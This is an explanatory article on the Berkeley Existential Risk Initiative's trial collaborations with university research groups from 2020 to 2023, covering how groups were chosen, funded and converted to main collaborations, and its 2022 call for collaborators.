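# BERI's trial collaborations with university groups and its 2022 call for collaborators

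## What did BERI offer university groups, and why did it begin with trials?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free administrative and operational help to university researchers working on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. It hires people for the researchers, buys what they need and pays the bills. By early 2022 most of BERI's collaborations were in AI research. In 2020 BERI began taking on new groups for a trial before deciding whether to keep them, and it publicly called for applicants every year from 2020 to 2023.

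Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017 to "improve human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". He asked a small grant-making fund for $50,000 and got $14,838, which was all the money it had. The fund's manager wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) that BERI appealed because a charity independent of any university could help several organisations at once and move faster than a university. The trials all took place under Sawyer Bernath, who has run BERI since 2020 according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

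### Why researchers with money still needed help

A professor can have grant money in a university account and still be unable to spend it on what the project needs this week. Bernath, who posts on the forum as sawyer, gave examples in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022): hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a monthly software subscription, paying a contractor in another country, and buying from a supplier the university doesn't deal with. BERI's calls for applicants also mention equipment and travel, including an Uber account that BERI keeps for its collaborators. None of this is expensive or difficult in itself, but Bernath argued that university administration makes it slow, which hurts people's morale as well as their schedules.

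In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large US funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, BERI (2017) attributed a small charity's advantage mostly to its size. It can try several contractors on short jobs and keep the good one. It can also decide quickly whether to spend money, and has few rules about what the money is for. BERI also argued that some useful jobs, such as turning research code into a package that other people can run, do little for a young academic, who needs papers, but might suit a contractor heading for industry.

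BERI's funder had formed a similar view. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), describes its staff's "impression" that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on support services. Neither BERI nor the funder gave figures for how long Berkeley or Oxford takes to do the same jobs, and the case in 2017 rested on a few testimonials from people BERI had already helped.

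Bernath didn't think the problem was peculiar to existential risk, either. In the 2022 post, Bernath considered whether these researchers face more bureaucracy because they attempt stranger projects, but called this unlikely. If Bernath is right, an organization like BERI could be useful to almost any department, and only BERI's mission limits it to existential risk.

For example, BERI lent a web developer to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley and BERI's first major collaborator, while CHAI was trying to hire one through the university. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a PhD at Berkeley, had built CHAI's website and was maintaining it.

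1. CHAI asks. In 2017 groups came to BERI with a gap they already knew about, and BERI's executive director vetted each task for impact and "replaceability" (presumably, whether someone else would do it anyway), in consultation with advisers.
2. BERI employs. The developer was BERI's contractor, so the job never had to pass through the university's hiring process.
3. CHAI directs the work. Milli or anyone else there could email the developer a request, and the developer usually dealt with it the same day.
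4. Donors pay. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI, exactly what the proposal had asked for.

BERI's budget split that sum into $241,400 for contractors on the CHAI collaboration and $162,490, or about 40%, for its own core operations, both over a year and a half. Core operations included the staff who find, vet and pay the contractors. That share matters for the later collaborations because even a group that wants only one subscription and a few flights needs someone at BERI to answer its emails.

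BERI could use the same arrangement for much bigger jobs. Open Philanthropy later recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning research engineers for CHAI, after conversations with professors and students convinced it that the centre could make more progress with more engineering support.

### From three centres to nine collaborators

BERI used to run a grants programme alongside its university work. It made its first two grants, of $100,000 each, in September 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In the January issue of *EA Organization Updates* (2020), a monthly digest of news from effective altruism organisations, BERI reported that it was winding the programme down. It would concentrate almost exclusively on collaborations with CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at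 Cambridge, and would cut its core staff to between 1 and 1.5 full-time employees by the end of the year.

That plan did not mention new collaborators. But in the same month Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 to BERI. The grant was for general support, so BERI could decide how to spend it, though Open Philanthropy said it intended the money to help BERI establish new collaborations. The January date comes from *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2020), the matching entry from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff had thought the idea of BERI serving more universities plausible in 2017, and it was part of the original argument for keeping BERI outside any one university.

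Bernath, again writing as sawyer (2020), published the open call, *BERI seeking new collaborators*, on 6 May 2020. BERI offered free services to "a wider set of university-affiliated groups and projects" and invited applications from research groups and individual researchers working on longtermist projects, meaning those aimed mainly at improving the long-run future. By then, BERI had provided over $1 million of support at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. Bernath also mentioned the pandemic, saying BERI was ready to help people try new ways of getting things done. Applications closed on 30 June, as BERI reminded readers in the May issue of *EA Organization Updates* (2020).

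The word "trial" appears nowhere in that call. It turns up in the July issue of *EA Organization Updates* (2020), where BERI announced that after a round of applications it had started trial collaborations with six groups:

- the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at UMass Amherst, under Phil Thomas
- Meir Friedenberg and Joe Halpern at Cornell
- the InterACT Lab at UC Berkeley, under Anca Dragan
- the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI)
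- Yale Effective Altruism, for discussion groups on existential risk
- Baobao Zhang and Sarah Kreps at Cornell

With the three existing centres, that made nine. The new collaborations varied widely. Each Cornell entry is just two named researchers, and the Yale entry is support for discussion groups, which is very different from lending engineers to CHAI. Some of the researchers also had links to CHAI. Dragan was already a CHAI professor, and Halpern's work appears in CHAI's news in the same issue of the digest.

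BERI kept recruiting this way, with another call in April 2021 and the next in *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)* (sawyer, 2022). The word "trial" first appeared in a call's title in 2023, when *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023) offered services that would be "difficult or impossible" to get through normal university channels.

### What a trial consisted of

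In a trial collaboration, BERI helped a group for a while and then decided whether to continue. If it did, the trial became what BERI called a "main collaboration". BERI used both terms in the May issue of *EA Organization Updates* (2021), where it reported that SERI's trial was the first to become a main collaboration and that the trials programme began in 2020.

BERI didn't state a length or spending cap for trials in its July 2020 or May 2021 notices. In the second notice, it referred readers to a separate post for more information. Some of the terms can still be inferred from what BERI did.

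The May 2021 notice promised successful applicants free purchases of equipment, food and software, the Uber account, and the hiring of experts for research support. It did not list a smaller set of services for groups on trial. Most likely, a trial group could ask for the same kinds of help as CHAI, and the difference was how much BERI would spend and for how long.

Trials varied in length. SERI's began in August 2020, and BERI announced its conversion the following May, about nine months later. The Autonomous Learning Laboratory started in the same batch but became a main collaboration only around January 2022, about a year and a half later, as BERI reported in *EA Organization Updates* (2022). Either trials had no fixed term or BERI was willing to extend them. Teesside University's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* records a project on existential risks of AI that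 ran from 13 January to 17 December 2021. Those eleven months would fit a trial of about a year, but the university didn't label the project a trial, so the record is weak evidence of how long trials lasted.

BERI paid for trials at least partly with money it raised itself. It announced its first public fundraiser in the November issue of *EA Organization Updates* (2020), with a target of $50,000 for new trial collaborations in 2021. By the December issue of *EA Organization Updates* (2020), it had raised over $60,000. Open Philanthropy's $150,000 grant probably funded the first six trials, given the grant's purpose, though the grant pages don't break the money down by group.

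Trials look cheap compared with SERI's conversion. That one collaboration came with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, more than the $50,000 BERI had set out to raise for all its new trials in 2021. If $50,000 had been the whole budget for another six trials, each would have had a little over $8,000. That figure could be well off, since BERI may have planned on fewer groups or had other money to add.

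Funding is also the clearest difference between trial and main collaborations. BERI tied SERI's move to main status directly to the grant, and it again credited outside funders when the Autonomous Learning Laboratory made the same move. Trsials seem to have run on BERI's general funds, and main collaborations on money that funders gave with a particular group in mind. This pattern is based on a few early cases, and BERI may have had other conditions as well.

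### Why start provisionally?

BERI gave no reason for starting with trials in the notices of July 2020 and May 2021. The closest it came to a stated reason was in its 2017 proposal, which described a "trialing policy" for contractors and employees. BERI tried people on small projects, typically for two months, before giving them larger ones that needed more of its time. It expected to try a few people per role before finding a good one, and it budgeted for that. Elsewhere in the proposal it called this "try before we buy". BERI seems to have extended this approach to the university groups it served, but this is an inference.

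Limited staff time is another likely reason BERI began with trials. It took on six new groups in the year it planned to shrink to one or one and a half core employees, and it didn't add core staff for some time. In *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*, sawyer (2022) described the job as BERI's first "core" hire since Bernath's own three years before; everyone else it had hired since then worked inside a particular research group. By then BERI had 22 groups. Elizabeth Cooper, who got the deputy's job, later calculated in *BERI is hiring* (2024) that 35% of the past year had gone to direct support of collaborations, including check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments and reimbursements. An open-ended promise to a group that turned out to need little, or to need help BERI was poorly suited to give, would have tied up scarce staff time. BERI would also have had difficulty identifying those groups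 in advance. It had told its funder in 2017 that much of its work was reacting to needs as they arose, which made results difficult to predict.

Trials may also have let BERI check its own choice of collaborators. In 2017 it proposed to treat satisfied collaborators as a sign of success, but only to the extent that it trusted its choice of them. BERI had years of experience with the Oxford and Cambridge centres and with CHAI, but it knew much less about somebody who had answered a forum post. This explanation fits some of the six better than others, since Dragan, at least, came from inside CHAI.

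The funding explanation has the most evidence. BERI had written in 2017 that it was hard to justify committing core staff to projects it might not have the money to finish. A trial let it start helping a group on general funds, then look for a longer-term funder once it had some experience of the group to show them. For SERI, that funder was the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's first grant to BERI had also been something of a trial, since one of the manager's reasons in 2017 was being able to check back in a year or two and see how helpful the grant had been.

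## How were trials judged, and which groups were kept?

BERI's calls for applicants include only conditions for applying, with no test for moving from a trial to a main collaboration. In the April 2021 call, which doesn't contain the word "trial", BERI invited university groups and individual researchers working on "long-termist projects". In the 2023 call, elizabethcooper and sawyer likewise asked only for academics whose research fitted BERI's mission.

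BERI could reasonably have judged a trial by how much the group used its help, how valuable the group's research was, and whether anyone would fund more help. It mentioned only funding when it announced conversions in May 2021 and January 2022.

BERI presented these conversions as its own decisions, without naming a panel or mentioning a board vote. Its core staff was so small that Bernath most likely made the decisions, perhaps with the board's approval. Funders also had some influence because they chose which collaborations to pay for, and SERI's funder explained its choice at some length.

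### SERI, the first conversion

SERI was new when it applied. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* gives its launch date as 15 May 2020, nine days after BERI's first open call. BERI started the trial that August. By the following spring SERI had 12 undergraduate affiliates, a research fellowship, an annual conference, speaker events, discussion groups and a Stanford course on preventing human extinction.

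The $60,000 grant came in April 2021, in a round of 27 grants that averaged about $61,000. Ozzie Gooen, a temporary "guest manager" at the fund, gave the reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). Some of the reasons were about SERI. Stanford's effective altruism community had done well in the past, SERI had senior mentors and a lot of activity, and the few people Gooen contacted who were close to the community gave "glowing reviews". Gooen called the grant "a fairly easy bet".

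The other reasons were about BERI. Gooen thought its operational help was useful, but valued BERI more as another way to fund things universities tend not to pay for, and suspected the most prestigious universities sometimes have the tightest rules. Gooen had used BERI to hire contractors for Foretold.io, a forecasting project, and was confident this would have been impossible without BERI. Gooen also guessed that a dollar given to BERI for a group would do somewhat more good than an extra dollar given to the group itself. BERI's grants typically pay for part-time help and small operational jobs across many of a group's projects, and helping existing projects run more smoothly seemed a safe use of money.

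Not much of the planned spending was on operations, though. The money was for:

- stipends and support for researchers, for about a year
- seed grants to graduate students working on existential risk
- a spring conference
- future Stanford courses on existential risk
- miscellaneous costs, including BERI's own core operations

Gooen's doubts were mostly about the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy already funded SERI, and both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted SERI to have more funders. But if the fund deferred to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money, it would not add an independent judgment of SERI. Gooen also worried about small grants to big organisations, which take a long time to evaluate and give the funder little influence, but SERI was still small enough that this didn't matter much.

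This is decent evidence that SERI looked promising, but weak evidence about the trial. Gooen didn't mention the trial or give any example of what BERI had done for SERI in the eight months since it began. The reviews came from people close to the Stanford community, and the good opinion of BERI was based partly on Gooen's experience as a client. The fund seems to have judged SERI's prospects and BERI's general reputation, and left BERI to judge how well the two had worked together.

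### How much depended on the money?

BERI tied SERI's conversion to the grant, writing in *EA Organization Updates* that it would happen "with this donation".

However, Open Philanthropy had given SERI its own support in January 2021, and the trial continued for months afterwards. So it apparently wasn't enough for a group to be well funded; somebody had to pay specifically for BERI's work with it.

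Even that may be too simple, because sometime after January 2021 Open Philanthropy also recommended $210,000 to BERI for stipends on SERI's summer research fellowship. This was three and a half times the $60,000 grant that BERI linked to the conversion. One possible explanation is that the larger grant was for a single programme, while the smaller one was for general support and covered some of BERI's own costs.

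By July 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was recommending about $1.1 million to BERI for its work with four groups. These were SERI, the Oxford and Cambridge centres, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then leaving Oxford to become an independent charity. SERI's share is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry, *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, lists $333,000 but is flagged "needs attention", while the EA Forum entry lists $125,000 from the same fund as of June 2022. Either amount is at least double the grant that came with the conversion.

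It seems more likely that BERI decided to keep SERI and then looked for a funder than that it made funding a condition. BERI was actively trying to find SERI more funders, and Gooen described grants of this kind as "requested". If funding was a condition, BERI would have kept SERI on trial or dropped it had the Long-Term Future Fund said no. Both explanations could be partly right, if BERI had already chosen the group but the date depended on the money. It would help to know of a trial group that BERI turned down despite a willing funder, or one that it promoted without outside money, but none of the documented cases is of either kind.

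### The other trials

In January 2022, BERI converted the trials of the Autonomous Learning Laboratory and of Sculpting Evolution, a biotechnology research group at MIT, so AI groups weren't the only ones it kept. BERI credited the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy for both conversions.

Open Philanthropy lists a $451,571 grant to BERI for the Sculpting Evolution collaboration, under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The Long-Term Future Fund's support therefore probably went to the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. The Sculpting Evolution grant was more than seven times SERI's $60,000. If BERI had a minimum sum in mind for a main collaboration, it can't be determined from these figures.

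BERI issued another call for collaborators in April 2021. By then it had provided over $2 million of support, double the figure it had reported a year earlier. Applications closed on 20 June, and by July BERI was launching five new trials. It had moved about as quickly in 2020. Its very small staff couldn't have investigated many applicants in depth in a few weeks. Such quick selection would make sense if BERI expected to learn most of what it needed during the trial.

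BERI's notice about the 2021 batch gave the number of groups but not their names. Sculpting Evolution may have been one of them. It wasn't among BERI's collaborators in July 2020, so its trial began after that. If it joined through the 2021 call, BERI promoted it after only about six months.

| Group | Trial began | Result | Reason BERI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | August 2020 | Main collaboration, May 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund grant |
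| Autonomous Learning Laboratory, UMass Amherst | Mid-2020 | Main collaboration, around January 2022 | Support from outside funders |
| Sculpting Evolution, MIT | After July 2020 | Main collaboration, around January 2022 | Support from outside funders |
| InterACT Lab, UC Berkeley | Mid-2020 | Not in either conversion notice | None |
| Friedenberg and Halpern, Cornell | Mid-2020 | Not in either conversion notice | None |
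| Zhang and Kreps, Cornell | Mid-2020 | Not in either conversion notice | None |
| Yale Effective Altruism | Mid-2020 | Not in either conversion notice | None |
| Five groups from the 2021 call | Mid-2021 | Unclear; may include Sculpting Evolution | None |

BERI had promoted two of the first six groups by January 2022, about a year and a half after their trials started. The other four had not necessarily failed, since their trials may still have been running or their work may have been complete. Yale's trial, for example, was for discussion groups, and two researchers at Cornell might have needed a contractor for only one project.

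BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022, the same number as its three original centres, six trials from 2020 and five from 2021 combined. A few of those groups could easily have left by then, though, because the 14 may also include groups that joined between the two calls.

In an anonymous comment that BERI published with a survey of its collaborators, one person described losing BERI's help after leaving their organisation. They no longer qualified for support and had to move their operations elsewhere, but would have liked BERI to help for longer. It is unclear from the comment whether this was a trial, but it shows that BERI's help could end for reasons unrelated to how useful it had been.

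### Krueger, Bowman and Teesside

Three smaller cases look like trials at first sight because each involved one academic or project and either a modest sum or a short period. The best documented is that of David Krueger, a machine learning researcher. He had just got a faculty job at Cambridge when the Long-Term Future Fund approved up to $200,000 for his new lab, in the same round as SERI's grant.

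Adam Gleave, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's regular managers, argued in the fund's report for new academic safety labs in general. Gleave wrote that CHAI was the only academic lab with a critical mass of people doing technical AI safety. Many PhD students who cared about safety ended up in labs that worked on something else, and Gleave had advised prospective students to give more weight to the quality of the programme than to the topic. More safety labs would spare students from choosing between the two. Gleave also estimated that graduates of these labs would save the six months to a year they would otherwise spend after the PhD reading the literature and clarifying their thinking.

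Drawing more AI researchers into safety was the biggest possible benefit, but also among the least certain. A large share of people in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, and Gleave thought the field was missing a much larger pool of AI researchers. A professor could recruit students who were interested in safety but knew little about it, and might change the minds of senior colleagues.

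Gleave didn't think this justified funding every lab that asked. Most of the best academic AI research happens at the top 20 or so universities, and Gleave expected labs elsewhere to attract weaker PhD applicants and have less influence. Gleave considered Cambridge good enough, though Stanford or MIT would have been more exciting. Enough senior safety researchers might also soon become professors that supervision would no longer be scarce, which would make one more lab matter much less. Even so, Gleave thought the grant "(barely) clears the bar" on its short-term value alone.

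Krueger had the kind of practical problems BERI exists to solve. Krueger had to make offers to students quickly because competing universities set short deadlines. The wider Cambridge group had only about two graphics processors per student, scattered across many small machines. The fund made its grant unrestricted so that Krueger could act fast, and accepted that some of the money might go to a student it wouldn't have picked. But it listed the grant under Krueger's name without mentioning BERI, so this isn't evidence that BERI was already involved.

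That evidence comes a year later, in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration*, which records $40,000 to BERI in April 2022. BERI's next call came a month after that, so Krueger didn't join through it. Open Philanthropy updated the amount to $140,050 in August 2023, which suggests that the collaboration lasted. Neither funder called it a trial. Krueger may have been one of the five unnamed groups from 2021, but by April 2022 a funder was paying specifically for BERI's work with him, and in the three known conversions that kind of funding came with main status.

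Samuel Bowman's case looks even less like a trial. Bowman, a professor at New York University, led a project to build a dataset and methods for research on language model alignment, which aims to make AI systems that produce text act as people intend. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended $40,000 to BERI for the project in June 2022. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024, so the original sum may have been different. The grant was for one defined project and covered three years, about twice as long as the Autonomous Learning Laboratory's trial. BERI could have handled the money without deciding whether to keep Bowman as a collaborator.

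Teesside University's collaboration fund is the most likely of the three to have been a trial. BERI had just finished raising money for new trials in 2021, and the fund's dates fit that, though it began more than three months before the 2021 call and so can't have come from it. The university marks the project as "Finished", which probably means only that its end date has passed. It gives no reason for the ending.

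If the project was a trial, BERI was less selective than Gleave about universities, since Teesside is not among the top 20 for AI. That would be reasonable, because Gleave was deciding whether to put up to $200,000 into a lab, while BERI could find out whether a group was worth helping for far less.

### The January 2022 survey

In January 2022 BERI asked its collaborators how much difference it had made. It wrote to 58 people, at least one from each of the 14 collaborations, and 28 replied. BERI reported these results:

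- 35% of the projects it had helped would not have happened otherwise.
- 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the researchers' time or effort.
- 1% became slower or more difficult because of BERI.

If the first two figures are right, BERI made no such difference to roughly 11% of projects. The 54% figure fits BERI's original argument about slow university administration. The 35% figure is more impressive but harder to check, because respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI.

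These figures are averages of people's answers, not a count of projects. The 1% comes from a question that only 23 people answered. Twenty-two put the share at zero and one put it at 20%, which averages to just under 1%. BERI acknowledged that this method treats every collaborator as having the same number of projects, which they didn't. If one researcher had a single project that depended entirely on BERI, and another had 19 that didn't depend on it at all, the method would give 50%, when the true share is one project in 20, or 5%.

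Just over half of the people BERI wrote to didn't reply. If none of their projects had needed BERI to happen, the 35% would fall to about 17%. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since busy academics ignore surveys even from organisations they like, but satisfied people may well have been more likely to reply. The respondents had also been getting a free service, which may have made their answers more favourable. Anonymity would have made it easier for them to complain, but it also meant nobody could check their answers against what BERI had done for them.

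The choice of recipients is a bigger problem for judging the trials. BERI deliberately favoured people it had helped recently, and 47 of the 58 had received help in 2021. The rest included people who had worked with BERI especially closely before then. A group that joined on trial, asked for one software subscription and then lost touch would have had little weight in the results, though a trial should identify exactly that sort of group. BERI also didn't separate trial groups from main ones. At least six of the 14 collaborations were the original centres or groups that had already moved from trial to main status, or were about to, and the big centres may have supplied many of the 58 names.

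BERI can't have relied much on this survey to choose which groups to keep, either, because the replies were anonymous and arrived in the same month that BERI announced its second and third conversions. It did use the results for recruitment, and sawyer linked to them in the call that May.

In written comments, several people praised quick replies, and one doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI. BERI removed identifying details and left out one comment that it couldn't make anonymous. The published complaints were mild. Apart from the person who had lost BERI's support, only one person made a real criticism. They said that BERI's advice was "generally 90% good but sometimes not", and that they should sometimes have followed their own intuition.

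## What did the 2022 call ask for, and who joined?

BERI's 2022 call for collaborators ran from 17 May to 26 June. By August, BERI had started trial collaborations with eight new university groups, compared with six in 2020 and five in 2021.

### Who could apply

The call was open to university-affiliated groups and individuals, and sawyer encouraged researchers of both kinds to apply if they were working on "longtermist projects". The call set no limits on country, field or seniority, so a PhD student with a relevant thesis would apparently have qualified.

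Those were conditions for applying. The call doesn't include the number of places, the budget per group or the criteria for choosing among groups that met the conditions. For more about BERI's services, sawyer referred readers to its FAQ.

BERI presumably considered a group's need for help as well as its subject, since a lab with an excellent safety agenda and an efficient purchasing office would have had little use for BERI. In 2017 BERI had vetted individual tasks for their impact and for whether someone else would do them anyway, and the same two criteria would work well for choosing groups. But it's unclear from the call how much weight BERI gave to need compared with the importance of the research.

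Successful applicants became eligible for free services, with no fixed sum. If BERI chose the wrong group, it would mostly have lost some staff time, at least until the group asked for something expensive, rather than losing a grant as a grant-maker would. It therefore made sense to accept some doubtful applicants and see how much they used the help.

BERI advertised the call on the EA Forum and repeated it there in *EA Organization Updates* on 16 June, ten days before the deadline. Both notices were most likely to reach academics who already followed effective altruism or knew someone who did. sawyer asked readers to pass the call on, which may have helped it reach a few others.

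### Eight new trials

BERI announced the eight trials less than two months after applications closed. BERI didn't mention the call in its short announcement, but given the timing, most or all of the eight very likely came through it. The word "trial" doesn't appear in the call, so applicants who read only the call wouldn't have known they were applying for a provisional arrangement.

The notice lists only the number of groups, eight, and links to a blog post describing them. BERI left out the number of applicants, so the eight could be nearly everyone who applied or a small fraction.

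The figure of eight is consistent with BERI's other counts, which rose from 14 university collaborations in January 2022 to 22 when it advertised for a deputy director later that year.

Krueger and Bowman probably weren't part of the batch. Krueger's grant came before the call opened. Bowman's came in June, the month applications closed, when BERI had barely begun its selection, so Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have investigated and approved the project because of that selection.

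### Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory

A better candidate is the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton, Jaime Fisac's research group. It uses control theory, game theory and AI to develop theory and algorithms for keeping robots, self-driving cars and AI assistants safe around people. One of its tools is the safety filter, which overrides a machine's planned action when that action would make an accident unavoidable. The lab demonstrated one in car racing in 2025. It also works on language models, and in 2026 a conference accepted one of its papers on misalignment in models trained on human feedback.

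In November 2023 the Safe Robotics Lab thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for supporting its "continuing collaboration with BERI". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed the grant as $52,000 for the "BERI-SRL Collaboration".

The collaboration began before November 2023, but the date is uncertain. The lab wasn't among the groups that BERI named in *EA Organization Updates* in July 2020. It probably didn't come through the 2023 call, which closed on 31 August, because that would have left barely two months for BERI to accept the lab, the collaboration to start and a funder to back it. The 2021 and 2022 calls are more plausible, and BERI may also have taken the lab on outside any call. The best guess is 2022, though only slightly, because that year's call brought in more groups than the 2021 one. A start in summer 2022 would also mean that the lab got its own funding after a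 little over a year, similar to the Autonomous Learning Laboratory's year and a half.

In the three known cases where BERI made a trial group a main collaborator, money for that group came with the new status. If BERI still worked that way in 2023, the Princeton lab had probably finished its trial or was about to.

The grant is weaker evidence that the trial had gone well because of how the fund chose projects. Each of its six recommenders estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation. An algorithm allocated money on behalf of each recommender in turn, and the recommenders discussed the results and revised their estimates. The donors could then adjust the amounts. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects that everyone found acceptable. The Princeton grant may therefore have needed only one enthusiastic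 recommender, who may have been judging the lab's research more than BERI's help.

### What changed in the 2023 call

BERI opened its next call on 14 July 2023, with Elizabeth Cooper, by then its deputy director, as co-author. The title now included "trial collaborators", so applicants could see from the start that the arrangement was provisional. BERI also added a one-page summary, which it recommended in the August issue of *EA Organization Updates* to anyone who wanted to know more about trial collaborations.

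In 2022 BERI described its past support as going to "longtermist projects". In 2023 elizabethcooper and sawyer left out "longtermist", wrote of "a variety of projects" and invited academics whose research aligned with BERI's mission. The mission was still to improve civilization's long-term prospects, so mostly the same research would have qualified. But academics no longer had to identify their work with a term from moral philosophy, which could matter to a robotics lab whose website is largely about cars and delivery robots.

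The 2023 call was also for "research groups and individual academics", where the earlier one had been for "groups and individuals". Yale Effective Altruism, which BERI had helped with discussion groups in 2020, would have fitted the older wording better. BERI didn't explain these edits in the call, and some may have been tidying, but together they made the call sound more like an offer to ordinary academics and less like one to people already involved in effective altruism.

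BERI also put more emphasis on need in 2023, describing its services as things that universities make difficult or impossible to get. It didn't require applicants to show that need, though an academic whose department could already provide all of these services would have had less reason to apply.

### From 22 groups to 37

BERI was collaborating with 37 university groups in January 2024. It reported taking on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year.

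| Call | Support BERI had provided by then | New groups | University groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Over $1 million | 6 | 9 in July 2020 |
| April 2021 | Over $2 million | 5 | 14 in January 2022 |
| May 2022 | Over $4 million | 8 | 22 later in 2022 |
| July 2023 | Over $6 million | About 16 (estimate for all of 2023) | 37 in January 2024 |

The estimate of 16 assumes that the previous record was the eight groups that joined in 2022. Adding 16 to the 22 groups BERI already had would give 38, one more than the 37 it reported. If those figures are right, almost no groups left, so nearly all of the 2022 groups were still with BERI about a year and a half after they joined.

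That conclusion could easily be wrong. BERI sometimes took on people outside its calls, as it may have done with Krueger. If two extra groups had joined in 2022, that year's total would have been ten, BERI would have added about 20 in 2023, and at least five groups would have left by January 2024. BERI may also have kept counting groups that had stopped asking for anything, since keeping them on a list took little effort.

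The growth is poor evidence that BERI chose well in 2022, because BERI decided how many groups to accept and had more capacity in 2023, when its full-time core staff grew from one person to two. Even then, each looked after between 18 and 19 groups, only slightly fewer than the 22 that Bernath had handled alone.

Even with the same applicants and standards, BERI could take more groups when it had more money. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for the university programme so that BERI could take a larger cohort in 2024. BERI's fundraiser for 2021 suggests that a trial cost roughly $8,000 or a little more. At that rate, the grant would pay for about eight more groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $60,000 for BERI's general costs in the round that supported Princeton.

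Good experiences with the 2022 groups may have encouraged BERI and its funders to expand. To judge whether the selection worked, it would be more useful to know how many of the eight groups became main collaborations, what they asked BERI to do, and whether they could have got it done without BERI.

### The programme in 2026

Working with university groups is now only part of what BERI does. In an undated version of its home page, probably an older one, BERI called this its "primary focus". On its 2026 home page, BERI puts university collaborations alongside fiscally sponsored projects. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives donations for a project that isn't a registered charity, and takes on the legal and financial duties that come with the money. BERI now supports policy and education work as well as research, and names AI safety as a current focus alongside existential risk.

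The services BERI advertises have also changed. The 2022 call mentioned equipment, food, software, travel and hiring experts. The 2026 page mentions financial management, HR, grant administration and compliance, which are closer to running an organisation's back office than to making quick purchases for researchers.

BERI was already handling larger projects in 2023. In the round that supported Princeton, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed BERI as the receiving charity for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which was due about $266,000, and as the recipient of $885,000 for the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The $885,000 was 17 times the Princeton grant. The programme was named after SERI, the first group BERI had moved out of a trial.

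These larger projects make BERI's current totals difficult to compare with the earlier ones. BERI reports more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017, over 550 people supported and over 150 groups and projects. The same page also gives the number of groups and projects as 115 and as 105, probably because BERI updated only some of the text. All three counts are cumulative and include projects outside universities, so they can't be compared with the 37 university groups of January 2024. The $33 million may also include BERI's old grants programme, while the $6 million in the 2023 call was only for administrative and operational support.

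BERI's annual reports summarise all its activities, so they would be a better guide to the university programme. But its *Transparency* page has reports only for 2020 to 2023, though the donor list there was last updated in July 2025.
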